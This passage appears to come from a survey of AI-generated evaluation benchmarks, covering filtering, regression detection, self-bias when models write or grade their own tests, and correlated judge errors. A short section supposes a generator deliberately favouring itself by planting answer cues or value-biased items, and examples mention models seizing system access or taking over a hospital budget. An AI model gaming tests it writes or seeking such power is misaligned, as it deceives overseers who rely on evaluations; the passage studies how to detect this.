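Filtering can undo gains in variety. *InfoSynth* (2026) reports that its generated coding problems were more novel and diverse than the ones they started from, but that filtering made them less novel. In one set, the filters removed 539 of 1,002 problems. The researchers think unusual problems are harder for the model to solve, so more of them fail the automatic check. Developers should therefore measure variety after filtering.

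*MetaBench-Harness* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator a record of earlier rounds and adds a filter that rejects copies. This seems a sensible way to address the generator's lack of memory, though the paper doesn't report how much the filter contributes.

### Does variety find faults?

More variety is worth the effort only if it exposes problems that a repetitive test misses. Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million generated tests of in-car assistants and chat model safety. Their basic search concentrates on kinds of request that have already caused failures, while a diversified version also rewards tests that differ from known failures. The diversified search found fewer failures but more types of failure on all five systems. A developer who only counted failures would choose the basic search and keep finding the same faults.

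In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) introduced seven defects, one at a time, into a customer-service agent for an airline to see whether a generated test and a hand-written one would detect them. For the generated test, a generator extracted 30 requirements from the airline's policy and wrote three scenarios for each (an ordinary case, an edge case and a difficult but harmless customer), using eight personas. The hand-written test consisted of 50 tasks from an existing benchmark. A test detected a defect if the agent's pass rate fell by more than 10 percentage points and the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero.

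Most of the result was predictable before any defect existed. A defect can only spoil scenarios that involve the part it breaks. If $b$ of those scenarios passed beforehand, the worst it can do is make all $b$ fail, so in a test of $N$ scenarios the pass rate can fall by at most

$$\frac{b}{N}.$$

Twelve generated scenarios involved the tool for cancelling reservations, and the agent had passed eight of them. Removing the tool could therefore lower the pass rate by at most 8/90, or 8.9 percentage points, which is under the threshold. All eight failed once the tool was removed, but the test did not detect the change.

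| Defect | Generated scenarios reached (of 90) | Ceiling, generated test | Drop, generated test | Drop, hand-written test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy rule deleted | 0 | 0 | 4 | −6 |
| Policy rule reversed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Cancellation tool removed | 12 | 9 | 8 | −4 |
| Tool parameter renamed | Not traceable | – | 10 | 12 |
| Every customer transferred to a human | 9 | 10 | 14 (detected) | −2 |
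| Policy cut to its first 40% | 51 | 49 | 2 | 14 |
| Conversation history cut to four turns | Not traceable | – | −4 | −8 |

Ceilings and drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop means the pass rate rose. The generated test detected one of the seven defects, and the hand-written test detected none. After the agent lost the cancellation tool, it failed all three hand-written tasks that it had previously passed using that tool. Its overall pass rate still rose from 25 to 27 of 50, because results on unrelated tasks changed between runs.

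The forced transfers lowered the score by more than their ceiling. Only nine scenarios mention transfers, but an agent that transfers everyone will fail customers with all kinds of requests. The ceiling is therefore reliable only if the list of affected scenarios is complete, and random variation between runs can also push a drop above it. A high ceiling doesn't guarantee a large drop either, since cutting the policy could affect 51 scenarios but barely changed the score.

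The generated test detected one defect and the hand-written test detected none, but that is no reason to prefer the generated test. With a threshold of 15 points, neither test would have detected any defects, and with a threshold of 5 points, the generated test would have detected two. When Yadav repeated part of the experiment with a retail agent, the hand-written tasks detected the forced transfers and the generated ones didn't.

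Yadav recommends scoring by category instead of averaging over the whole test. On the 12 scenarios that involve the cancellation tool, the pass rate fell by 67 points, with an interval from 42 to 92, a drop that is easy to see. Category scores also distinguish changes that harm the agent from changes that accidentally help it. Deleting the policy rule improved the agent's results by 31 points on the 13 hand-written tasks that involved it, because the agent had been applying the rule too strictly.

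Scoring by category is harder when nobody knows what broke. Yadav knew which tool was missing, so he could pick the right 12 scenarios. A developer checking an ordinary update would have to compare all 30 requirements, at three scenarios each, and some would appear to get worse by chance. Small categories are also noisy. The hand-written tasks that involved the tool showed a drop of 43 points in a single run, but only 14 points when Yadav ran each task three more times. Looking only at the nine scenarios that mention forced transfers would have lost the one detection of that fault.

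Variety seems to have helped a little. A set of 30 ordinary scenarios detected none of the seven defects, while mixed sets of the same size detected the forced transfers in 5 of 20 random draws. The evidence on personas is unclear. Detections rose from 2 in 140 trials with one persona to 22 with four, then fell to 11 with eight, but the sets with more personas were also larger.

This is a single-author pilot with one example of each type of defect, and one model played the agent, the customer and the judge. Each scenario ran only once in the main experiment, and Yadav devised the category scores after seeing the main results. The conclusion that more scenarios aren't the answer is also a little too strong. It holds for the deleted rule, which no scenario reached. But ten times as many independent scenarios in the same proportions would make the error small enough to justify a lower threshold,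 and the missing tool would then show up in the overall score.

The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies equally to tests of behaviour. Suppose that 4 of 100 power-seeking scenarios involve access to computer systems, and that a model declines extra access in all four. If an update makes it seize access at every opportunity, its elicitation rate on those scenarios rises from 0% to 100%, but the overall rate rises by only 4 percentage points. A developer can count such scenarios before running the test, and write more of them or report their rate separately.

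## Does a generated test favour the model that wrote it?

Developers often give a generated test to several models, including the one that wrote it. *Self-bias* is the advantage a model gains on a test that it wrote, scored, or both.

Several of the faults already described can make a generated test favour the model that wrote it. A model tends to make the same mistakes when writing the answer key as when taking the test. It may choose subjects that it handles well, and questions in its own style may be easier for it to follow. If it also scores the responses, it may give higher scores to text that resembles its own.

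### How a repeated mistake earns a point

A model that writes a wrong answer key for the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem will probably give the same wrong answer when it takes its own test, and be marked correct.

Suppose a generator and a rival model would each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. The generator writes the answer key, so ten answers in the key are wrong, and it repeats all ten mistakes when it takes the test.

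| | 90 items with correct keys | 10 items with wrong keys | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 90 | 10 | 100% |
| Rival | 81 | 0 or 1 | 81% or 82% |

Suppose a model writes a 100-question test with ten wrong answers in the key. If it makes the same ten mistakes when it takes the test, it scores 100. Suppose a rival also answers ten questions wrong, but its mistakes are spread evenly, so nine fall on questions with correct keys and one on a question with a wrong key. The rival loses nine points for those nine mistakes and another nine for correct answers that the key marks wrong. It loses one more point for its tenth mistake unless that answer happens to match the key. The rival therefore scores 81 or 82, which is 18 or 19 points below the model that wrote the test, even though the two models are equally accurate.

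The gap is smaller if the generator is less consistent. If it repeats five of its mistakes and makes five new ones, it scores 90%. The gap disappears if the rival has all the same misconceptions, because then both models score 100%. Wrong keys therefore cause self-bias only to the extent that models make different mistakes.

A similar problem could affect tests of behaviour. A model that sees taking over the hospital's budget as ordinary diligence might accept the budget as a target, and then find no power-seeking when it judges the conversation.

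### Self-bias in maths and language tests

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, measured self-bias with seven models that served as both generators and targets, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Generated tests differ in difficulty, so they divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same test. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $\bar a$ is the reference average, its self-bias is

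$$\mathcal{B}=\frac{a_{\text{own test}}}{\bar a_{\text{own test}}}-\frac{a_{\text{human test}}}{\bar a_{\text{human test}}}.$$

For example, a model that scores 80% on its own test when the reference average is 64% has a relative score of 1.25. If it scores 69% on a human-written test when the average is 60%, its relative score there is 1.15, and its self-bias is 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics, with the MATH benchmark as the human-written test, and 0.058 in language understanding, with MMLU-Pro. Both figures are relative differences, not percentage points. The 0.103 means that a model's accuracy on its own maths test was, on average, 10.3% above the group's. The human-written test does not affect the average self-bias because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative scores on any one test must average 1.

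Some models had probably seen the human-written questions in training. Yuan and colleagues ran a statistical check and found signs of this for two of the seven models in maths and four in language understanding. Having seen the questions inflates a model's score on the human-written test and so hides some of its self-bias. Because of the cancellation, this distorts the figures for individual models but not the average.

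Dividing by the reference average doesn't fully correct for difficulty, though. Suppose a strong model writes a hard test, on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 40%. The weak model writes an easy test, on which it scores 85% and the strong model scores 95%. The models' relative scores on their own tests are 1.20 and 0.94, which average 1.07. The formula then gives an average self-bias of 0.07, even if both tests are fair. Some of the measured self-bias could therefore come from strong generators writing harder tests.

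### How much comes from wrong keys?

Yuan and colleagues then tried to measure the effects of style, subject matter and answer keys separately.

| Source of self-bias | Questions | Answer key | Maths | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human-written, reworded by the model | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Subject matter | The model's, reworded by o3-mini | o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong keys | Human-written | The model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |
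| All together | The model's | The model's | 0.103 | 0.058 |

They attribute 67% of self-bias in maths and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. These percentages are shares of the three parts' total, and that total is larger than the self-bias the parts are meant to explain (0.137 compared with 0.103 in maths). The parts evidently overlap, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

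The evidence that wrong keys matter most is still fairly good. In that part of the experiment, all the models answered the same human-written questions, so a generator couldn't gain by writing easier or harder ones. But the size of the effect may be different on generated tests, because a model will get more keys wrong if the human-written questions are harder than the ones it would write itself.

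The estimate for subject matter is weaker because o3-mini stood in for human annotators. Two of the seven generators are also OpenAI models, and if o3-mini shares some of their misconceptions, its answer keys would favour them.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own keys at least as often, on average, as with keys from the group as a whole. Let $p_i(y)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives answer $y$ to a question. If each of $T$ models writes a key and then answers independently, the average gain from using its own key instead of one from a random member of the group is

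$$\frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\sum_y\big[p_i(y)-p_j(y)\big]^2.$$

This sum of squares can't be negative, and it is zero only if all the models answer alike. The result holds on average, but not for every model. A model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time will match its own earlier answer only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If the key came from a model that always answers A, it would match 60% of the time. An inconsistent model can therefore score higher with another model's key than with its own.

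### Combining several generators

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, also called Silencer, combines several generators in four steps:

1. Each generator lists attributes for the questions, such as the topic or the number of reasoning steps. It then sees every generator's list and merges the best entries into the one it will use.
2. After the generators have written their questions, a randomly chosen generator rewords each one without changing its meaning.
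3. All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it compares their answers and reasoning, then decides on the final key.
4. A program combines the tests, taking more items from some generators than from others.

To set the weights in the last step, the program starts with an equal mix and calculates how well the models' scores on each generator's test correlate with their scores on the mix. Tests with higher correlations get more weight, and the program repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing.

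The table shows the results for maths. The correlation is between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on MATH. The original self-bias is higher here than in the first experiment, which used a smaller group of reference models.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared attributes only | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.80 |
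| Revised keys only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, weighted mix | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two methods of writing items, the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, and average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The procedure used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the reduction in self-bias comes from mixing generators, and much of that effect is dilution, since each model writes a smaller share of the test. A model with an advantage of 0.100 on its own items should have an overall advantage of about 0.033 if it writes a third of the test and 0.014 if it writes a seventh. The measured self-bias was 0.031 for an equal mix of three generators and 0.008 for an equal mix of seven. Increasing the number of items per subtask from 50 to 200 did not change the self-bias of an equal mix, which stayed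 at about 0.021.

Dilution doesn't correct the wrong keys. The third step raised the share of correct keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini, so roughly one key in ten was still wrong. A mixed test spreads the benefit of these errors among the generators, so a target that wrote none of the items could still be at a small disadvantage.

Weighting the generators adds little to an equal mix, especially when there are few of them. With three generators, the weights lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. Weighting also relies on the generators making different errors. If five of seven share a misconception, their tests will tend to agree, and the program may give less weight to the two that are right.

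### Writing the test and scoring it

Translation has no single correct answer, so a model that benchmarks translations has to both write the source texts and judge the results. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich examined both roles using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per translation direction, all three translated every text, and the model that wrote a text scored its translations from 1 to 6.

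Xu and colleagues converted the scores to ranks. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on its two rivals' tests, so a negative number means its own test favours it. The table gives average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages for which models have relatively little training text. Tied translations evidently share the better rank, which is why all the averages are below 2.

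| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 | −0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 | −0.55 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude came last on the other two models' tests, so a developer who used only Claude to write and score the test would have wrongly concluded that it was the best of the three. If each model's ranking on its own test is excluded, the table is consistent with a single order, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third, although some of the margins are tiny.

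Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the test by having MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models, score the translations. They also had the models judge translations of human-written texts, which isolated the effect of scoring.

| Model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Scores the translations | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
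| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing a test and the bias from scoring it compound. All three models showed significantly more self-bias when they did both than when they only wrote the test. Only Claude showed more than when it only scored. The scoring-only experiment used different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a neutral judge would help more than a neutral writer.

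*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also finds self-bias in scoring. Eight models ranked anonymous answers to medical questions. They ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than models from other families did. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers when asked to rank overall quality instead of applying detailed scoring criteria.

### Repetitive texts

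Xu and colleagues think the bias from writing the test comes largely from a lack of variety. In a language it knows poorly, each model uses its own narrow set of phrases, which may also be easier for it to translate. Among the Bemba and Aymara texts, 22.3% of Gemini's and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's got stuck repeating the same words, while none of Claude's did. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole string as "various other activities".

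That example makes Gemini's advantage look larger than it was. Gemini produced 89 repetitive texts in the two languages. The reported percentages imply that its translations removed the repetition in 12 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Claude. The repetition rates also do not match the amount of self-bias from writing, which was greater for GPT-4.1 than for Gemini.

Changing the variety of the texts tests the explanation better. For each model, Xu and colleagues compared the 50 texts most similar to its other texts, 50 random texts, and the 50 least similar. The table shows the self-bias from writing alone.

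| Texts selected | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar | −0.24 | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| Random | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.05 |
| Most varied | −0.17 | −0.20 | 0.05 |

Selecting varied texts reduced self-bias, but mostly in comparison with the worst texts. Compared with a random selection, the reduction was only 0.04 to 0.10. The method also requires generating about four times as many texts as the test needs. When the models also scored the translations, changing the texts did little to correct their bias as judges, and self-bias on the most varied texts was still −0.25 for Gemini, −0.27 for GPT-4.1 and −0.60 for Claude.

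Another problem is that models tend to write texts that are easier to translate when they are asked to supply a reference translation with each one. For Bemba, Gemini's error score on MetricX-QE fell from 8.49 to 2.73 when it also had to write a translation. Self-bias remained when Xu and colleagues dropped this request, so the request isn't the only cause.

### Why the translation results may not generalize

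Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English. For translation from English into Bemba and Aymara, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. Xu and colleagues also had the models write and score ordinary chatbot prompts. With English prompts, self-bias was −0.02 for Gemini and 0.01 for Claude, but −0.21 for GPT-4.1, almost the same as its −0.22 with Bemba prompts, so writing in English doesn't reliably prevent self-bias.

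A low figure can also mean that the test is too easy to reveal a preference. For translation from Chinese into English, the average scores on Gemini's test were all between 5.998 and 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score on its own test, but there was almost no room for a difference.

The other difficulty is that the study defines "true" quality only by the view of two rival models. Suppose three models are equally good, two always rank themselves first, and the third is fair. The fair model gives itself an average rank of 2. On each rival's test it shares second and third place with the other model, for an average of 2.5. The formula then gives it a self-bias of −0.5, although it has none. MetricX-QE gives independent support for the bias from writing, but the problem remains because the comparison still uses the rivals' texts.

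Using no outside standard would be worse. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge can seem biased just because it scores its own responses higher, when they may really be better.

### Does self-bias occur in other tests?

Self-bias can also change a ranking outside low-resource languages. *RankJudge* (2026) tests judges with pairs of conversations about machine learning, biomedicine and finance. The generator puts a flaw in one conversation of each pair, and the judge has to identify the flawed conversation and the flaw's location and type.

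GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on the test it generated, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. On the test that Opus 4.7 generated, Opus 4.7 rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98). The exact positions are uncertain because the second test had only 107 pairs and the judges ranked third to ninth in the original test had very similar ratings. But each generator ranked higher on its own test while the rest of the ranking hardly changed, which is good evidence that a generated test favours the model that wrote it. Some of the advantage may come from the model using the same definition of, for example, an evasive answer both when it writes the test and when it judges.

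Several other studies find little or no self-bias on average:

- *DevBench* (2026) used three generators for code-writing tasks and found no systematic advantage for their own families. The rankings from the three sets of tasks correlated at 0.91 or more.
- *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) had four model families generate tests of spotting anomalies in text. Each family's advantage on its own test was close to zero, and none came first on it.
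- In *RoleConflictBench* (2025), a test of how models handle conflicting social roles, GPT-4.1 had no advantage on scenarios it had written.

If wrong keys are the main cause, self-bias should shrink when the keys come from outside the generator. In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) had three models propose questions about whether a software version satisfies a given rule. For example, version 1.0.5 doesn't satisfy ">1" in the package manager Cargo, where that rule means 2.0.0 or later. Chen and Liu discarded the models' answers and used a key only if two independent programs agreed on it.

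The test found no statistically significant self-bias, and Gemini did significantly worse on its own items. But with only 60 items per generator, the test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1 did 10 points better on its own items, and the standard error of that gap is nearly 6 points.

A small average advantage can also hide large exceptions. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 750 tasks, written by several model families, that required external tools. The average advantage on a family's own tasks was only 0.5 percentage points, but GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others.

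### Strength, difficulty and favouritism

A gap like GLM-5.1's could mean that its family wrote easy tasks, rather than tasks that favour its own models. To tell which, a developer needs other models' scores on the same tasks.

On Zheng and colleagues' computer science tests, Qwen models were 3.1 points less accurate on items from their own family than on other items. The whole panel of models was about 4 points less accurate on the Qwen-written items than on the average of the other sets, so the Qwen models may have had an advantage of about 1 point on their own items after allowing for difficulty. Claude did 9.1 points worse on its own items, which were about 3 points harder for the panel, so difficulty explains only part of that gap. These adjustments are rough, because the panel's figures leave out items that needed a judge and include the generator's own family.

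A generator's family can also score higher because its models are better. In *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests whether models understand characters' motives, models from the generator's family scored 5.88 points higher overall. Their lead was no larger on the model-written tasks than on the rest, so it probably reflects ability rather than self-bias.

### Could a generator favour itself on purpose?

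A model that writes tests for itself or its successors could try to influence the results. It might include subtle cues about which answer to pick, or write items that treat its own values as safe and penalize models with different values.

The studies by Yuan and Xu don't test whether a model favours itself deliberately. Their measurements would look much the same if the model were just repeating its habits, and habits seem enough to explain the results. In the translation prompts they published, Xu and colleagues don't tell the model that it will take the test. The "(PICK THIS)" labels in Anthropic's 2022 questions probably came from training data, so they aren't good evidence of intent either.

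Researchers could give a model the same request for a test many times, varying only who they say will take it. If the model's advantage on the tests grew when it was told that it would take them, that would be evidence of deliberate favouring. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the model might detect that it was being tested.

### When is a generated test still usable?

The safest approach is to leave the generator and other models from its family out of the comparison. In *RankJudge*, changing the generator barely affected the ranking of the other 19 models. Removing only the generator may not be enough, because judges in the medical study also favoured answers from other models in their family.

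A generated test can also work when the generator is much stronger than the targets. Xu and colleagues had their three leading models write and score Bemba tests for three weaker open models. All three tests ranked Gemma 3 first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 third. GPT-4.1's test placed Qwen3 about a quarter of a rank lower than the other two tests, but this didn't change the order. The three open models were far apart in quality, so the result doesn't show that a strong generator could separate two similar models.

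A developer who wants to compare all the leading models sometimes has to include the ones that wrote the test. The developer can then have several model families write the items and recalculate each model's score without the items its own family wrote. Kamiński and colleagues did this for their whole leaderboard. GLM-5.1 fell from 50.3% to 46.4% and from second place to third, while the rest of the order was almost unchanged. The recalculated scores cover slightly different sets of items, so the sets need to be similar in difficulty.

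## Can checking and real source material repair generated items?

Excluding the model that generated a test from the comparison removes that model's advantage, but its mistakes stay in the test. Developers can try to reduce those mistakes by having a judge or human reviewers reject bad items, or by giving the generator real documents and software so that it has less to invent.

### What a filter leaves behind

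Suppose a generator writes 1,000 items, of which 200 are bad. A judge rejects 70% of the bad items and 10% of the good ones. That leaves 60 bad items and 720 good ones, so 7.7% of the test is still bad.

Now suppose the judge shares the generator's misconception on half of the bad items and passes all 100 of them. It rejects 70 of the other 100, so 130 bad items remain, or 15.3% of the test. The developer could add a second judge and keep only the items that both accept. This helps a lot if the judges' errors are independent, but hardly at all if both share the misconception.

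| Filter | Bad items left | Good items left | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20.0% |
| One judge, independent errors | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Two judges, independent errors | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| One judge, shared misconception | 130 | 720 | 15.3% |
| Two judges, shared misconception | 109 | 648 | 14.4% |

Testing the judge on planted mistakes might not reveal the problem. The judge might well reject 70% of them, because planted mistakes don't come from the generator's misconceptions.

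### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies.

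The 60% probably overstates how often models share misconceptions. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as making the same error. An estimated 6.5% of MMLU's keys are wrong, and as models improve, those questions make up a growing share of their apparent errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims. If the two judges accept shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

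$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 1%. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, both judges accept 4.2% and 3.3% of false claims, respectively. Using more accurate judges would help more than using judges from different families. If each accepted 5% of false claims, both would accept 2.0%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

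In the experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the rate from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Choosing a judge from another family may reduce favouritism, but it does little to prevent wrong answer keys. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts and corrected for a tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

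Developers can detect some of these errors without knowing the right answers. As Gorbett and colleagues point out, a judge that agrees both that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72 must be wrong about one of them. A developer could similarly show the judge each two-option item twice, once with the generator's key and once with the key reversed. A judge that approves both versions isn't checking the key. But a judge that shares the generator's misconception would pass this check, because it would consistently accept the wrong key and reject the right one.

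Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective sample size of similar items also works for similar judges, and gives

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39}=2.2$$

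independent votes. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. However, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority views.

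### Judges that can't answer the question

A judge has particular difficulty checking an answer it couldn't have given itself. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had people mark 1,200 responses to maths, reasoning and finance questions as right or wrong. Models then had to pick the correct response from pairs. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement with the human labels, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

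When GPT-4o graded responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on questions it had answered incorrectly. A human-written reference raised the latter figure to 0.80. A weak judge with good references can beat a stronger one without them. When grading one response at a time, the small Qwen 2.5 7B reached 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own.

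People may not have to write the reference answers, as long as they check them. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, its own answers, once people had confirmed them, worked about as well as human-written ones (agreement of 0.61 and 0.69, not a significant difference). Deliberately wrong references reduced agreement to 0.21, below the 0.46 with no reference.

This is a problem for filters that show the judge an item with its key, since a wrong key could mislead the judge in the same way as a wrong reference. It would be safer for the judge to answer the item before seeing the key.

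Well-known tests also contain wrong reference answers. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers to maths and reasoning questions were wrong or inconsistent. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3.

Current models can answer far more of these questions, so there are fewer items they can't judge. But those are the hard items a developer needs to compare leading models. A trait like power-seeking has no reference answer. The closest substitute is probably a set of borderline cases the developer has already decided, such as the scheduler who agrees to take on a second wing of operating rooms.

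Many filters score an item's quality instead of judging whether its answer key is correct. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* reports that scores given without a reference vary between runs and cluster near the top of the scale. If item scores do the same, whether an item passes the cut-off depends partly on chance.

A high average score is also hard to interpret. Four leading models rated 200 questions from *SPM-Bench* (2026), a generated test about a type of microscopy, at an average of 4.08 out of 5. The researchers treat this as strong evidence of near-expert quality. The score would be more convincing if the same models had also given low scores to deliberately spoiled questions.

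### What human reviewers cost and miss

Human checking is slow when the items require expertise. Krumdick and colleagues' new finance questions each took about an hour to write. Checking is faster, but experts still needed about 24 minutes to solve each generated finance or machine learning problem. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 items once would take 400 hours, so most developers check a sample.

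Reviewers also disagree, even when they are given the correct answer. In the Krumdick study, three people with finance degrees graded every response this way. They were unanimous on only 54% of responses, and the researchers discarded 13% because the graders reached no consensus or their consensus was "not sure".

In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), two reviewers judged 98.2% of 110 generated answers acceptable, though their agreement on correctness was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47). They did much worse at checking which narrow category a question belonged to, where agreement was 28.6%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A developer who uses such categories to measure coverage can't be sure what the counts mean.

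The choice of coefficient can make agreement look better than it is. The annotators who checked *YourBench* questions scored 0.71 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that stays high when most ratings are the same. If 80% to 85% of their ratings were "valid", that score means two annotators agreed about 80% of the time, when chance alone would produce 68% to 75% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the same ratings would be roughly 0.15 to 0.4. The annotators evidently agreed that most questions were valid, but agreed much less about which ones were invalid.

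Reviewers can be too strict as well as too lenient. For *DeepStress* (2026), three annotators checked generated documents, some meant to be factual and some not. They recognized nearly all the false documents but often marked the factual ones as false. Reviewers can be too lenient when an item reads well. Crowd workers gave high fluency ratings to an Icelandic set in which fewer than half of the sampled items were valid.

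### Choosing which items to inspect

A random sample gives an unbiased but rough estimate of the share of bad items. If 100 randomly chosen items contain no bad ones, up to 3% of the whole set could still be bad (with 95% confidence).

A random sample can also miss a fault confined to one category. Suppose one of 16 equal categories has an inverted answer key. A random sample of 16 items would miss that category 36% of the time, whereas a sample with one item from each category would always include it.

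The rejected items also need checking. In the first filtering example, the judge rejects 140 bad items and 80 good ones, so 36% of the rejected items are good. If most of those 80 are about the same unusual situation, the filter has made the test narrower.

Reviewers who see only the items on which the judges disagree will miss misconceptions that the judges share, because these lead the judges to agree. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on models' internal activity to find false claims that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% on new datasets, where chance is 50%. Reviewers therefore still need a random sample of the items that every judge accepted.

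A small set of human labels can correct a judge's estimates. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

### Giving the generator something to look up

A generator makes fewer mistakes if it doesn't have to rely on memory. In *AutoBencher*, Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo help that the models being tested didn't have. For history, science and economics, it wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. For maths, it wrote Python code that computed the answer. For questions in other languages, it wrote in English and used a translation system.

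Using Wikipedia articles also made the test harder. The best models correctly answered every economics question written without them, and the median model scored 95%. On the questions written from articles, the best model scored 68%. A complete run cost about $15.

For the knowledge questions, crowd workers checked each answer against a paragraph that GPT-4 Turbo had picked from the article, and read the full article only if the paragraph didn't contain the answer. Doctoral students checked the maths. About 5% of the answer keys were wrong, with rates of about 3% in maths and economics and 7% in history and science. Checking that a key matches the source doesn't show whether a second answer would also be right, or whether the question makes sense to someone without the article. One published question asks what a carbon ratio "below normal" is, and its key is "2.0 to 2.5% below normal".

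AutoBencher searches for topics that produce new model rankings, whereas most developers hope a generated test will reproduce known ones. Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on existing economics tests but 16th of 17 models on questions about Fordism, a system of mass production. This may be a real gap in its knowledge. Li and colleagues found that fresh questions on the same topic gave nearly the same scores, and that human-written questions on the chosen topics were also harder and produced more unusual rankings than existing tests. Still, a model's score on a topic picked for its unusual ranking is weak evidence of its knowledge of economics in general.

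*YourBench* aimed to reproduce known model rankings, and its results are both better and worse than the published correlations suggest. Its generated tests ranked eight models in exactly the known order, but that match depended on the order of two nearly tied models. Averaging the published subject scores gives 69.6% for Qwen1 72B and 69.3% for Qwen2.5 7B, a gap well within the margin of error.

The correlation of 0.30 for single subjects is misleadingly low. It pools 56 scores from seven subjects, so it partly reflects differences in difficulty between subjects. Within social science and within virology, the published scores give ranking correlations of about 0.9.

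Absolute scores changed a lot, and not always in the same direction. Llama 3 70B scored 92% on the original social science questions and 51% on the generated ones, but in virology its score rose from 56% to 62%. In social science, seven of the eight models scored between 46% and 52% on the generated test, although their original scores ranged from 80% to 92%. The researchers describe the generated questions as more challenging, but when strong and weak models all score near 50%, many questions may also have wrong answer keys or be unclear without the source.

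Source documents help less with tests of behaviour. Li and colleagues used none for their safety questions, since the correct response to a harmful request was always to refuse. For tests of power-seeking, a real job description could at least show the generator which decisions a scheduler normally makes.

### Scenarios that look like tests

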